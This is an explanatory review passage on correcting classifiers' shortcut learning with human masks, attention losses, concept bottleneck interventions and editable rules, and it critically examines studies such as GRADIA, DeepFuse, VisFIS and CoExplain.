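Accuracy did improve when training examples were scarce. In a separate experiment, a pretrained network was fine-tuned on 1, 5, 10 or 50 photographs of each gender, each paired with a mask. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random member of a class above a random non-member (0.5 is chance). Averaged over ten random selections of photographs, the masks raised AUC by 7.7, 5.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent respectively over fine-tuning on the labels alone. The balance between the two losses hardly mattered as long as the attention loss was included.

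It makes sense that masks help more when there are fewer photographs. With one photograph of each gender, almost anything in the picture could explain the label, and a mask rules out most of it, whereas with 50 of each the labels already rule out much of it. Ross and colleagues saw something similar with their tiny coloured pictures. When they forbade the network from using anything but the corners, it reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, against almost 10,000 without any marks. However, neither experiment gave both methods the same amount of human time. The person who drew a mask on each of 100 photographs could have labelled more photographs instead, and at 50 per class this might well have gained more than the 1.9 per cent from masks.

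### When overlap rises and people disapprove

Gao and colleagues also compared GRADIA with an attention branch network, which they fine-tuned on 433 masks because more of its maps needed correcting. They scored the maps by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the mask divided by the total area they cover. Fine-tuning raised the attention branch network's score from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of its maps that people judged reasonable fell from 22.9 to 5.9 per cent, and the average rating fell from 2.96 to 2.81. GRADIA scored 0.36, and people judged 81.6 per cent of its maps reasonable.

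Overlap can differ from human judgement. In a made-up example, a person fills 30 cells of a picture. A map that covers 6 of those cells and 2 cells of background has an overlap of 6/32, or 0.19. A map that covers 20 cells of the person and 39 of background has an overlap of 20/69, or 0.29. The second map scores higher because it covers more of the person, even though it also covers nearly all of the background.

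The annotators' answers fit this account. After fine-tuning, 739 of the 750 maps from the attention branch network included enough detail to tell the gender, but 706 also included unrelated objects, up from 576 before. For GRADIA, only 112 maps included unrelated objects. Gao and colleagues invented GRADIA, so they had an interest in the outcome, and another team might have got better results from the older method. Still, the disagreement between the two measures is hard to dismiss, because both come from the same maps.

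Mitsuhara and colleagues relied partly on a deletion test, which erases the warm areas bit by bit and records how far the network's score drops. A sharp drop is taken as the sign of a good map, but a map can also do well on this test by being too big. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) found this problem with masks for photographic composition, such as diagonals or the rule of thirds. Deleting the regions that people had marked lowered the score far more than deleting random regions of equal size, but masks that were much too large, or that covered the whole picture, could lower it even more. People should therefore look at the results of any method meant to improve a network's attention.

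### The DeepFuse trial

The gap between map and mask is also a crude measure when the mask is rough. A good map might fade from 1 at a man's nose to 0.3 at his ears. The mask is 1 over the whole face, so GRADIA's loss penalises the lower values at the ears even though all the attention is on the face. RES, the training method behind DeepFuse, allows for both rough masks and the mismatch between an all-or-nothing mask and a graded map. Like GRADIA, it combines a prediction loss with an attention loss, and Sun and colleagues report that it did better than GRADIA in benchmark tests.

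For their trial with 12 engineers, Sun and colleagues planted a shortcut in a gender classifier. They drew a green star in the corner of a third of the training photographs of men and none of those of women. In the validation photographs, which the engineers corrected, and the test photographs, they put a star on every photograph of a woman and none of a man. The classifier was right on 74 per cent of photographs without stars, but it mislabelled more than three-quarters of the starred photographs of women.

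Each engineer confirmed or redrew masks on the validation photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned one classifier per engineer. For comparison, they fine-tuned a classifier with an ordinary loss and no masks.

| | Correct labels | Overlap with the person | Reasonable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuning with masks (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

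Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 31 of the 35 percentage points gained in accuracy. The masks added about four, or roughly 20 more correct answers on a test set of 500 photographs. The improvement in attention is more convincing, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of that as well.

The stars make the accuracy figures hard to interpret. In both the validation and the test photographs, a star always meant a woman. Fine-tuning on the validation photographs could therefore teach the classifier a new shortcut, the opposite of the old one. A classifier that looked only at the star would have scored 100 per cent on the test. Ross and colleagues described the same problem, but here it affects the final test as well as the choice of settings.

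It is unclear which method benefits more from this flaw. The masks cover the person and leave out the corner, so the attention loss should discourage any use of the star. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to discourage it, so its 79 per cent may depend more on this new shortcut. In that case the true advantage of the masks is larger than four points. But the attention after ordinary fine-tuning was mostly reasonable by the tool's own count, which suggests that the network did not rely entirely on the star. A test with stars on a random half of the images of each gender would show which method benefits more, and the researchers could have run one with little extra effort.

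The significance test also has a problem. Sun and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy ($p<0.00001$) from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every result in one group with every result in the other, with 12 results on each side. They fine-tuned 12 classifiers with masks, but there seems to have been only one without masks, so the test appears to count that one 12 times. If masks made no difference, a single ordinary classifier would still come last among 13 about once in 13 attempts, a probability of nearly 8 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Fine-tuning several classifiers without masks, each with a different random order of the pictures, would have given the test a second group of separate results.

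### Absorbing corrections without retraining

Fine-tuning in DeepFuse took at least a few hours, so the engineers drew their masks one day and came back the next to see the result. Two of them asked for a tool that would show the effect as they drew.

Heo, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process*, came close to this for data that change over time, such as yearly medical check-ups. Their networks have attention built in. For each patient, one part of the network produces a weight $\beta^{(t)}$ for every year $t$ and a set of weights $\gamma^{(t)}$ for the features recorded in that year, such as age or blood pressure. The prediction is

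$$\hat y=h\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^{(t)}\,\gamma^{(t)}\odot v^{(t)}\Big)$$

where $v^{(t)}$ is the patient's record for year $t$ in a form the network can use, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $h$ turns the sum into a risk. A physician can read the weights directly and mark each feature as "attend", "not attend" or "I don't know". The last option is a sensible one that the image tools lack.

The usual next step would be to fine-tune the part of the network that produces the weights. With only a few corrections, it tends to fit those patients too closely and do worse on others. The Neural Attention Process avoids this by treating the corrections as an input:

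1. A small network turns each corrected record into a list of numbers.
2. The program averages these lists and derives from them a summary $z$ of everything the physicians have marked.
3. The part that produces the attention weights receives $z$ along with the new patient's record, and its output depends on both.

The network has to learn how to use $z$. In the first round of corrections, it is trained on many random subsets of the marked records so that it learns to adapt to any set of corrections. After that, a new correction changes only $z$, and the weights can stay fixed. The correction still affects all later patients, much as MultiverSeg's stored outlines affect later images.

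Heo and colleagues also rank what the physicians should look at, since nobody can inspect 34 features over four years for thousands of patients. They start with the patients the network is least certain about. They then rank each patient's features by setting the attention on one feature to zero and measuring how much the prediction changes. If a predicted risk of 0.7 drops to 0.4 without the patient's age, age gets a score of 0.3 and goes near the top of the list. This requires no retraining and worked better than the other feature-ranking methods they tried.

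In one comparison, they estimated which training examples did the most harm to the network's predictions, removed those examples and retrained the network. The table gives the AUC for three diseases and the accuracy for identifying bad posture in squats.

| | Heart failure | Cerebral infarction | Cardiovascular disease | Squats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.607 | 0.639 | 0.602 | 84.3% |
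| Retrained without harmful examples | 0.613 | 0.642 | 0.588 | 83.6% |
| Corrections, with fine-tuning | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.619 | 84.3% |
| Corrections, without fine-tuning | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.637 | 86.9% |

The method that incorporates corrections without fine-tuning scores highest on every task, but the margins are a few hundredths, and repeated runs varied by one to three hundredths. Removing bad data barely helped, but it also took no physician's time, so the methods were not compared on equal budgets. Heo and colleagues used an older network for the first two rows and their own design for the last, so part of the gap may come from the design rather than the corrections.

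The evidence for the ranking is cleaner because ranked and random selection were compared using the same network. On the heart failure task, 100 patients chosen by the ranking raised the AUC as much as 400 chosen at random. People also spent less time on each response when the most influential features came first.

The network had wrongly classified one patient, a 30-year-old woman who developed cardiovascular disease, as safe. The physicians thought it gave too much weight to her age and cholesterol, which were unremarkable, and too little to her smoking. After two rounds of corrections, the weight had shifted to smoking and the prediction was right.

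Before anyone can use this method to make quick corrections to an ordinary image classifier, an engineer has to add and train a part that produces the network's attention weights and accepts a summary of past corrections.

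## Whether a corrected explanation means corrected behaviour

GRADIA and DeepFuse both improved attention maps far more than accuracy. Accuracy may have had little room to improve. Training may also have changed the maps without much changing the decisions, because an attention map is only a measurement of a network, and a penalty can change the measurement alone. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by planting shortcuts in pictures of clothing and measuring four things.

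### Four separate measurements

- Robustness is accuracy on test pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.
- Reliance is what the network's decision depends on. The researchers show it the garment alone on a plain background, then the shortcut alone, and subtract the second accuracy from the first. A network that scores 80 per cent on garments and 30 per cent on shortcuts gets +50.
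- Plausibility is the agreement between the map and the mask. Their main score is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the mask.
- Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well the map identifies the pixels that the network's answer depends on.

The fidelity score combines two deletion tests like the one that Mitsuhara and colleagues used. One run blanks out the map's highest-ranked pixels first, and the other starts with the lowest-ranked. With a faithful map, the answer should change early in the first run and late in the second. The score is

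$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the original answer survives step $i$ of the highest-first run and 0 if it does not, and $L_i$ is the same for the lowest-first run. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight. With only four steps, the weights would be 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the answer changed at once in the highest-first run but survived three steps in the other, the score would be about 1.55.

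Fidelity does not measure whether the network is using the right evidence. If a network relies on a coloured square in the corner, a faithful map highlights the square. Highlighting the garment instead would look plausible but misrepresent what the network relies on.

### Planted shortcuts, with the right answer known

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted garments from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background photograph from the class paired with the garment, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training pictures, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The program that pasted the garments also supplied their outlines as masks, so nobody had to draw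 them.

They used two networks, a ResNet18 (a common convolutional network) trained from scratch and a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. For each, they tried four additions to the prediction loss:

1. Sufficiency also shows the network the garment alone and asks for the correct label.
2. Uncertainty covers the garment and penalises a confident answer.
3. Invariance penalises attribution outside the mask.
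4. Alignment penalises any mismatch between the map and the mask.

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to change the network's input. Invariance and alignment are attention losses, applied here to an input gradient.

Sufficiency changed behaviour the most, although its effect on the attribution maps was modest. It raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and shifted reliance towards the garment most consistently. Invariance and alignment improved the maps more, moving up to 14 points of attribution into the mask on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

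All the accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because each method's results use the value of $\lambda$ that scored best on the random-shortcut test itself. The best of five values will tend to look good even if the method does nothing. The comparison between methods is less affected, because each had the same five tries.

The gains were largest where the shortcut was strong and separate from the garment, as with the square and the closely matched backgrounds. None of the methods helped noticeably on pictures without a planted shortcut. The methods often lowered accuracy on test pictures where the shortcut still held, as one would expect if the network uses the shortcut less. The vision transformer had less room to improve but showed a similar pattern.

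The researchers also computed the maps in six different ways. Invariance and alignment clearly improved the maps made with the input gradient, which was used in training, and with two related gradient methods. They helped less, and less consistently, with three methods that hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. This is a bad sign because hiding part of a picture tests more directly whether the network needs it.

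Fidelity followed no clear pattern. When the square matched the garment 95 per cent of the time, ResNet18 trained with all four additions scored better on robustness, reliance and plausibility, but the fidelity of its maps fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the map towards the garment more than it had shifted the decision. The uncorrected network's maps could score well on fidelity just by highlighting the square.

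### How a map can improve on its own

Suppose the square's shade $s$ is 0 in every training picture of a shoe and 1 in every training picture of a shirt, and the network's score for "shirt" is

$$f(s)=3s^2-2s^3$$

The score is 0 for every shoe and 1 for every shirt, so the network classifies them all correctly from the square alone. But the gradient is $6s-6s^2$, which is 0 at both $s=0$ and $s=1$. An input-gradient map would therefore show no attribution on the square in any training picture, and a penalty on that attribution would be zero even though the network still relies on the square.

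In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in a small network with two input features, one of them forbidden. After training with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, the network's decision boundary did not depend on the forbidden feature close to each training point, but it bent between the points. Adding a strong penalty on large weights straightened it. They also proved, for a simpler class of statistical models, that the gradient penalty works across all inputs only if the model is very smooth. Smoothing a model that much can reduce its accuracy.

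Removing the square from the picture, by contrast, forces the network to learn something about the garment. If every garment appears on the same plain background, $s$ has the same value for shoes and shirts, so no function of $s$ can tell them apart. But the original pictures remain in the training set, and the network can still use the square in those, which may be why sufficiency reduces reliance on the shortcut without ending it.

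Heo, Piratla and colleagues changed the input in another way. During training, their program searches for the alteration of the forbidden region that most harms the network's prediction, and trains the network to answer correctly despite it. They tested this on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where ordinary networks had learned to use the background. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8 per cent with ordinary training, 68.2 with the gradient penalty and 78.5 with the alterations. The test pictures had a uniform background, which favours any method that makes a network ignore the background.

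The gradient penalty is still useful when combined with the alterations. In another test, a decoy that revealed the digit filled half of each picture. Accuracy on the worst digit was 46.2 per cent with the penalty alone, 51.4 with the alterations alone and 95.8 with both. A region that large can vary in too many ways for the program to search them all, so the alterations leave some reliance on it, which the penalty reduces.

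Neither approach works well against a tint over the whole picture, because the tint covers the garment too. The garment keeps its tint when it is cut out, so the network can still use the shortcut under sufficiency. A map that stays inside the garment satisfies invariance and alignment, whether the network is using the garment's shape or its colour. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied also spread across the whole picture, so masks would presumably do little against them. An engineer who knew about a tint could randomise the colours of the training pictures, which needs no masks.

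### X-rays from the wrong hospital

On real medical images, too, better maps do not always come with better accuracy. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) began with simple drawings of one or two crosses, plus a box whose position indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong one in the test. On these drawings, networks whose maps overlapped the masks more did better.

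They then trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two sources. In the training data, 90 per cent of the healthy patients came from one source and 90 per cent of the sick patients from the other. The test data reversed this pattern. The mask was a circle that left out the image's edges. A second task was to detect pneumonia. Here the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, and the masks were boxes around the affected areas.

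GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues penalise gradients outside the mask. ActDiff makes a copy of each picture, shuffles the pixels outside the mask, and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original and the copy. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the shuffled copies alone. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between map and mask.

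| | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC on the heart task but did not improve the overlap. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but was no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the best AUC and slightly less overlap than ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between overlap and AUC on either X-ray task, and doubt that such maps can reveal whether a network has learned a shortcut. They suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the mask that also occurs outside it, so the map highlights both places.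 A mask also doesn't stop a network from learning a shortcut that lies inside it.

Balancing the training data worked better than any of these methods. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task when the researchers removed the link between disease and source, and 0.76 on the pneumonia task when they removed the link between disease and the X-ray's direction. Those networks were also tested on balanced data, so the comparison is not exact. But a hospital that can collect balanced X-rays should probably do that before it asks a radiologist to draw masks.

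### Whether the person's marks make the difference

An attention loss can also help for reasons unrelated to the person's knowledge. For example, a penalty on gradients tends to make a network smoother wherever the marks are. Shrestha and colleagues found that some methods helped just as much when the marks were random. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) later studied this problem in visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture.

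VisFIS combines the same four additions that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested one by one. Ying and colleagues tested it on computer-generated scenes, using a different mix of question types from the one in training. Accuracy was 36.8 per cent with ordinary training, 39.1 when the program also hid random parts of the picture, and 43.8 with VisFIS. It fell to 33.3 when VisFIS used random marks, so the real marks mattered.

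Alignment was the most effective single addition here, at 41.6 per cent, just ahead of sufficiency at 40.9. This is hard to reconcile with the clothing experiment. These networks, however, receive a list of detected objects rather than pixels, and Ying and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend beyond that setting. The test-time change was also in the questions, whereas the clothing experiment randomised a visual shortcut.

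Yet the improvement does not seem to come from better agreement with the marks. Maps from the full VisFIS method agreed less with the marks than maps from ordinary training did (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29). Across 4 million individual predictions, when the map was faithful, the network was right about 90 per cent of the time if the map agreed fully with the marks and about 12.5 per cent of the time if it disagreed as much as possible. When the map was unfaithful, agreement made essentially no difference to accuracy.

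They also checked whether right-reason scores, such as accuracy when the network is given only the marked objects, could predict which networks would do well on the new questions. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on those questions, and adding the right-reason scores gave 0.852. So reliance tests can reveal a known shortcut, but they are not a general way to predict how a network will do on new data.

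In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested six correction methods with deliberately poor feedback. Like Ross and colleagues, they used pictures of digits with grey squares whose shade gave away the digit during training. Simulated users marked the whole square, only its top half, or an irrelevant patch elsewhere. A network trained without corrections scored 78.9 per cent on test pictures with random shades. The table shows how much four of the methods changed that score, in percentage points.

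| | Whole square | Half the square | Irrelevant patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Altered copies (CE) | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| Influence functions (RBR) | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |

CDEP improved the network by nearly the same amount wherever the marks were, so a person who used it would get credit for an improvement that barely depended on their correction. RBR worked well with correct marks, but irrelevant ones ruined the network. The penalty of Ross and colleagues did well, and it needed only a few dozen marked pictures to overcome the effect of the squares, compared with about 1,000 in their test with tiny coloured pictures.

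CE adds copies of the marked pictures with the marked pixels randomised. Like sufficiency, it changes the input and does not depend on any map, but it needed many more marked pictures than the gradient penalty did. Unmarked pictures still contain the intact shortcut, and they easily outnumber a few altered copies. Marking only half of a square causes a similar problem, because the rest of the square remains in the copy.

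Friedrich and colleagues also let a network train for 50 rounds on the shortcut before applying the corrections. All the methods except CDEP and RBR restored its accuracy. This test is closer to the usual steering task, repairing an existing network, than most of their other experiments, in which they applied the corrections from the start of training.

### Better masks and messier pictures

The gradient penalty worked on grey squares, which suggests that the clothing experiment may have given attention losses too little weight. Ross and colleagues advised making the attention loss about as large as the prediction loss. Dembinsky and colleagues never set $\lambda$ above 1, although their invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss. They reply that even small values of $\lambda$ shifted the maps and that larger ones added little, but this doesn't show whether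 larger values would have changed the model's behaviour.

Defenders of attention losses can also argue that the masks are at fault, because an outline of a garment shows where the object is but not which parts of it matter or why. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, took their target from physics instead. Their network finds the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. They trained it to attend to areas of high stress around the tip, which they calculated with an established formula. They report that the network generalised better.

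Dembinsky and colleagues also trained networks to attend to misleading targets, such as a small square in the bottom right corner. The maps moved towards these targets too, but matched them less closely than the physical target, which gives the defenders some support. However, the networks did not get worse at finding the crack, which is good evidence that a network's map can change without its decision changing. Their measure of generalisation is lenient, because it counts a result as valid if the network marks exactly one connected patch, wherever that patch is. They accept that attention losses can be useful when the target reflects the real cause of the answer.

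Their own experiment is artificial in the opposite direction, because each picture has one garment, an exact mask and one planted shortcut that the researchers already know. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that many methods for removing shortcuts require someone to identify them first.

Many photographs of harmless skin lesions include a coloured patch that no experimenter planted, and networks learn to use it as a shortcut. None of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared improved on the ordinary network's 88.4 per cent accuracy, even though one of them cut the share of the patch area highlighted by an explanation map from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent. A different kind of map still highlighted 34.7 per cent of the patch area for the same network, down from 63.6. Friedrich and colleagues count the lower scores as a success, but the scores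 would also fall if the correction had mainly changed the map. The corrected maps also exposed another possible shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs, which a network could start using once it stops using the patch.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each group of lesions. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered the share of cancers the network recognised from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. The uncorrected network had probably treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, and so caught some cancers by luck. Combining the penalty with altered pictures gave 69.6 per cent on the harmless lesions and 70.4 per cent on the cancers, so the corrected network still missed about nine more cancers in every hundred than the uncorrected one.

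## Correcting the concepts a network reasons with

Dermatologists associate irregular streaks in a skin lesion with cancer. If a network computes a value for "irregular streaks" on the way to its answer, a person can correct that value directly when the network misses streaks in a photograph. A mask on the photograph only marks a region, and cannot record that the region contains irregular streaks or that the network missed them.

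Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts for this purpose. The first part, $g$, turns the input into a short list of named concepts. The second part, $f$, computes the answer from that list and nothing else. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training it on examples that carry both an answer $y$ and concept labels $c$:

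$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the prediction loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises each neuron for departing from its concept label. Alternatively, the engineer can train the two parts separately and give $f$ the true concept labels as its training input.

Suppose $f$ scores a lesion as $2a-3b+0.5$, where $a$ is the presence of irregular streaks and $b$ is the presence of a typical pigment network, a sign that the lesion is harmless. For one photograph, $g$ gives $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$. The score is $1.8-2.4+0.5=-0.1$, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts to a 0.475 probability of cancer. A dermatologist sees that the pigment network is not typical and sets $b$ to 0, which raises the score to 2.3 and the probability to 0.909.

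This concept intervention corrects the prediction for only one photograph. It does not change the weights, so if $g$ computes 0.9 and 0.8 for a similar lesion, the probability will be 0.475 again.

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. A program replaced the network's concept values with the true ones from the dataset, so no people took part. Correcting just two concepts on each X-ray cut the typical error in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird classifier also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the test assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

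### Reusing a correction on similar cases

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) makes interventions last by storing them in a memory attached to the network. When a person corrects some concepts, the program saves the correction together with the network's internal encoding of that input. For each new input, it measures the distance to the saved encodings. If the nearest one is close enough, the program applies the correction saved with it. Otherwise, the network predicts as usual. A second lesion that resembles the first would then get $b=0$ without the dermatologist having to correct it again.

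If the distance that counts as close enough is too large, the program applies corrections to unrelated cases. Steinmann and colleagues therefore look for the largest distance at which the stored corrections do not lower accuracy on data with known answers.

They also fine-tuned the network on the data behind the corrections for comparison. In the digit tasks in the table, the network classifies a handwritten digit as odd or even, and the concept is the digit itself.

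| | No corrections | Fine-tuning | Stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, in altered copies of known photographs | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Digits, with a colour shortcut | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% |

Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tasks, including by 13 points on the coloured digits. The corrections for the digits came from pictures without the shortcut, which are the pictures an engineer would want for retraining. The bird task was an easy test of the memory, because the new photographs were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of the ones it had stored. All the corrections came from a dataset, so none contained human errors.

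Accuracy rose from 20.1 to 85.9 per cent on the coloured digits for which the memory found a match. The overall rise was much smaller, so the memory can have matched only about a tenth of the pictures.

A memory has practical advantages that the accuracy figures don't measure. Adding a correction takes no gradient steps, and a person who finds a bad correction can simply delete it, which is much easier than removing its influence from fine-tuned weights. The memory can also flag new inputs that resemble past mistakes. On the coloured digits, it separated mistakes from correct answers with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the network's own confidence, but on ordinary bird photographs the two were about equal.

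### Removing a concept for every input

If a network relies on a concept irrelevant to the task, the simplest correction is to remove that concept's influence. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) made this possible for networks already trained without concept labels.

To add the concept "stripes", the program takes 50 pictures with stripes and 50 without, and fits a straight boundary between the network's internal features for the two groups. The concept's vector $c$ is perpendicular to that boundary. For a new picture with features $h$, the concept value is $\langle h,c\rangle/\lVert c\rVert^2$, which measures how far the features extend along $c$. A small linear classifier then learns to predict the class from these values, so an engineer can read how much weight each concept has for each class.

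A classifier trained on photographs of tables that all include a dog might give "table" weights of 2 for dog, 1.5 for legs and 0.5 for wood. Setting the dog weight to 0 changes the score of every photograph in which the network detects a dog. But it also halves the total weight for "table", which makes the network less likely to choose "table" over other classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore restore the total by scaling up the remaining weights, here to 3 and 1. In ten cases where the researchers knew which shortcut of this kind the network had learned, removing it raised accuracy from 65.6 to 68.6 per cent, and rescaling raised it to 75.0. Fine-tuning on pictures without the shortcut reached 85.9.

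Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, then tried to find the shortcuts themselves. Each worked through nine classifiers. For each classifier, they saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and ticked the ones to remove. They saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

| | Accuracy on the affected class |
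|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Volunteers' choices removed | 71.9% |
| Best concepts removed, chosen with test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on pictures from the new setting | 82.4% |

All 30 volunteers improved the classifiers on average, while removing the same number of concepts at random made them slightly worse, so the volunteers' judgement clearly mattered. This is stronger evidence than most studies of attention maps provide. Fine-tuning improved the classifiers about twice as much, but it needed pictures from the new setting, such as keyboards without a cat. The study did not count the time needed to collect those pictures. It also left out the time needed to discover which class had a problem, because the interface had already selected it. An engineer without such pictures would benefit from taking the 34 seconds to remove concepts by hand.

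### What people do when they can intervene

Simulated users make whatever corrections they are programmed to make, and they are always right. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave real people sliders for changing the concept values, and the model's answer updated as the sliders moved.

In the first study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. In the second, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. A model suggested moves in every game but the first, using concepts that described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The researchers divided the players into eight groups, which differed in the model's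 accuracy and in whether they saw concept values, sliders or attention maps.

| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People with sliders | 12 | 52 |
| People who used them | 7 | 23 |
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Interventions that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Many people with sliders never used them, and only about one intervention in seven or eight changed the answer. Furby and colleagues count 48 of the 93 dermatology interventions and 83 of the 243 blackjack interventions as attempts to correct an error. In the rest, people seem to have been exploring how the model would respond, so an unchanged answer did not always mean a failed correction.

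Doctors who intervened diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who did not. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The blackjack players showed no significant difference either. The published table gives 83.3 per cent for players who intervened and 84.7 per cent for those who did not, but the overall average of 83.6 fits only if the two labels have been swapped. People chose whether to intervene, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the sliders caused it.

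People's corrections usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think that concepts carry different weight in the models than they do for people, so a person may carefully correct a concept that has little influence on the answer. Blackjack players who saw the concept values but had no sliders did somewhat better than players with no explanation. Players who intervened agreed with the model more often, but without a reliable gain in accuracy, which suggests that the sliders can make people trust a model too much.

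### Editing the rules together with an algorithm

Sliders change the concept values but not how the model combines them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a tool that lets people rewrite how the values are combined. The user draws a decision tree, and an algorithm suggests improvements. For example, the tree might predict a high price for a house if its grade and living area both exceed certain thresholds.

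1. The program converts the tree into a neural network. Each test in the tree becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". Two tests with outcomes $p$ and $q$ combine as $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$, which is 1 only if both are 1, and so acts as "and".
2. The program trains this network on data. The user can restrict the training to the thresholds or let it rearrange the whole tree. Two further penalties discourage predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, and changes to its structure.
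3. The program fits a new tree to the trained network and displays it beside the user's own. The user can accept all of it, part of it or none.

Chen and colleagues compared CoExplain with editing by hand and with a tree that people could only read. Their 43 participants worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five attributes. The researchers deliberately created a disagreement by training the AI on one part of the data and giving participants a guideline rule drawn from another part.

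| | Read only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits per task | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time in minutes | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

CoExplain halved the editing time and recovered about half the accuracy that manual editing lost on the original data, but the remaining loss of nine points is a substantial side effect. The gains on the guideline data are harder to credit to the participants, because they started from a tree that the researchers had already extracted from a network trained on those data. The interface also had no statistically significant overall effect on performance with the guideline data. The study shows that algorithmic help makes editing easier, but not whether editing beats retraining, because no group simply retrained the AI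 on the guideline data.

People also did not always want the most accurate rule. In a preliminary study with 14 participants, most preferred rules that matched their own logic over a more accurate guideline rule. One remarked, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". If steering means bringing a network closer to what a person expects, it can succeed and still make the predictions worse.

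### When a true concept gives a worse answer

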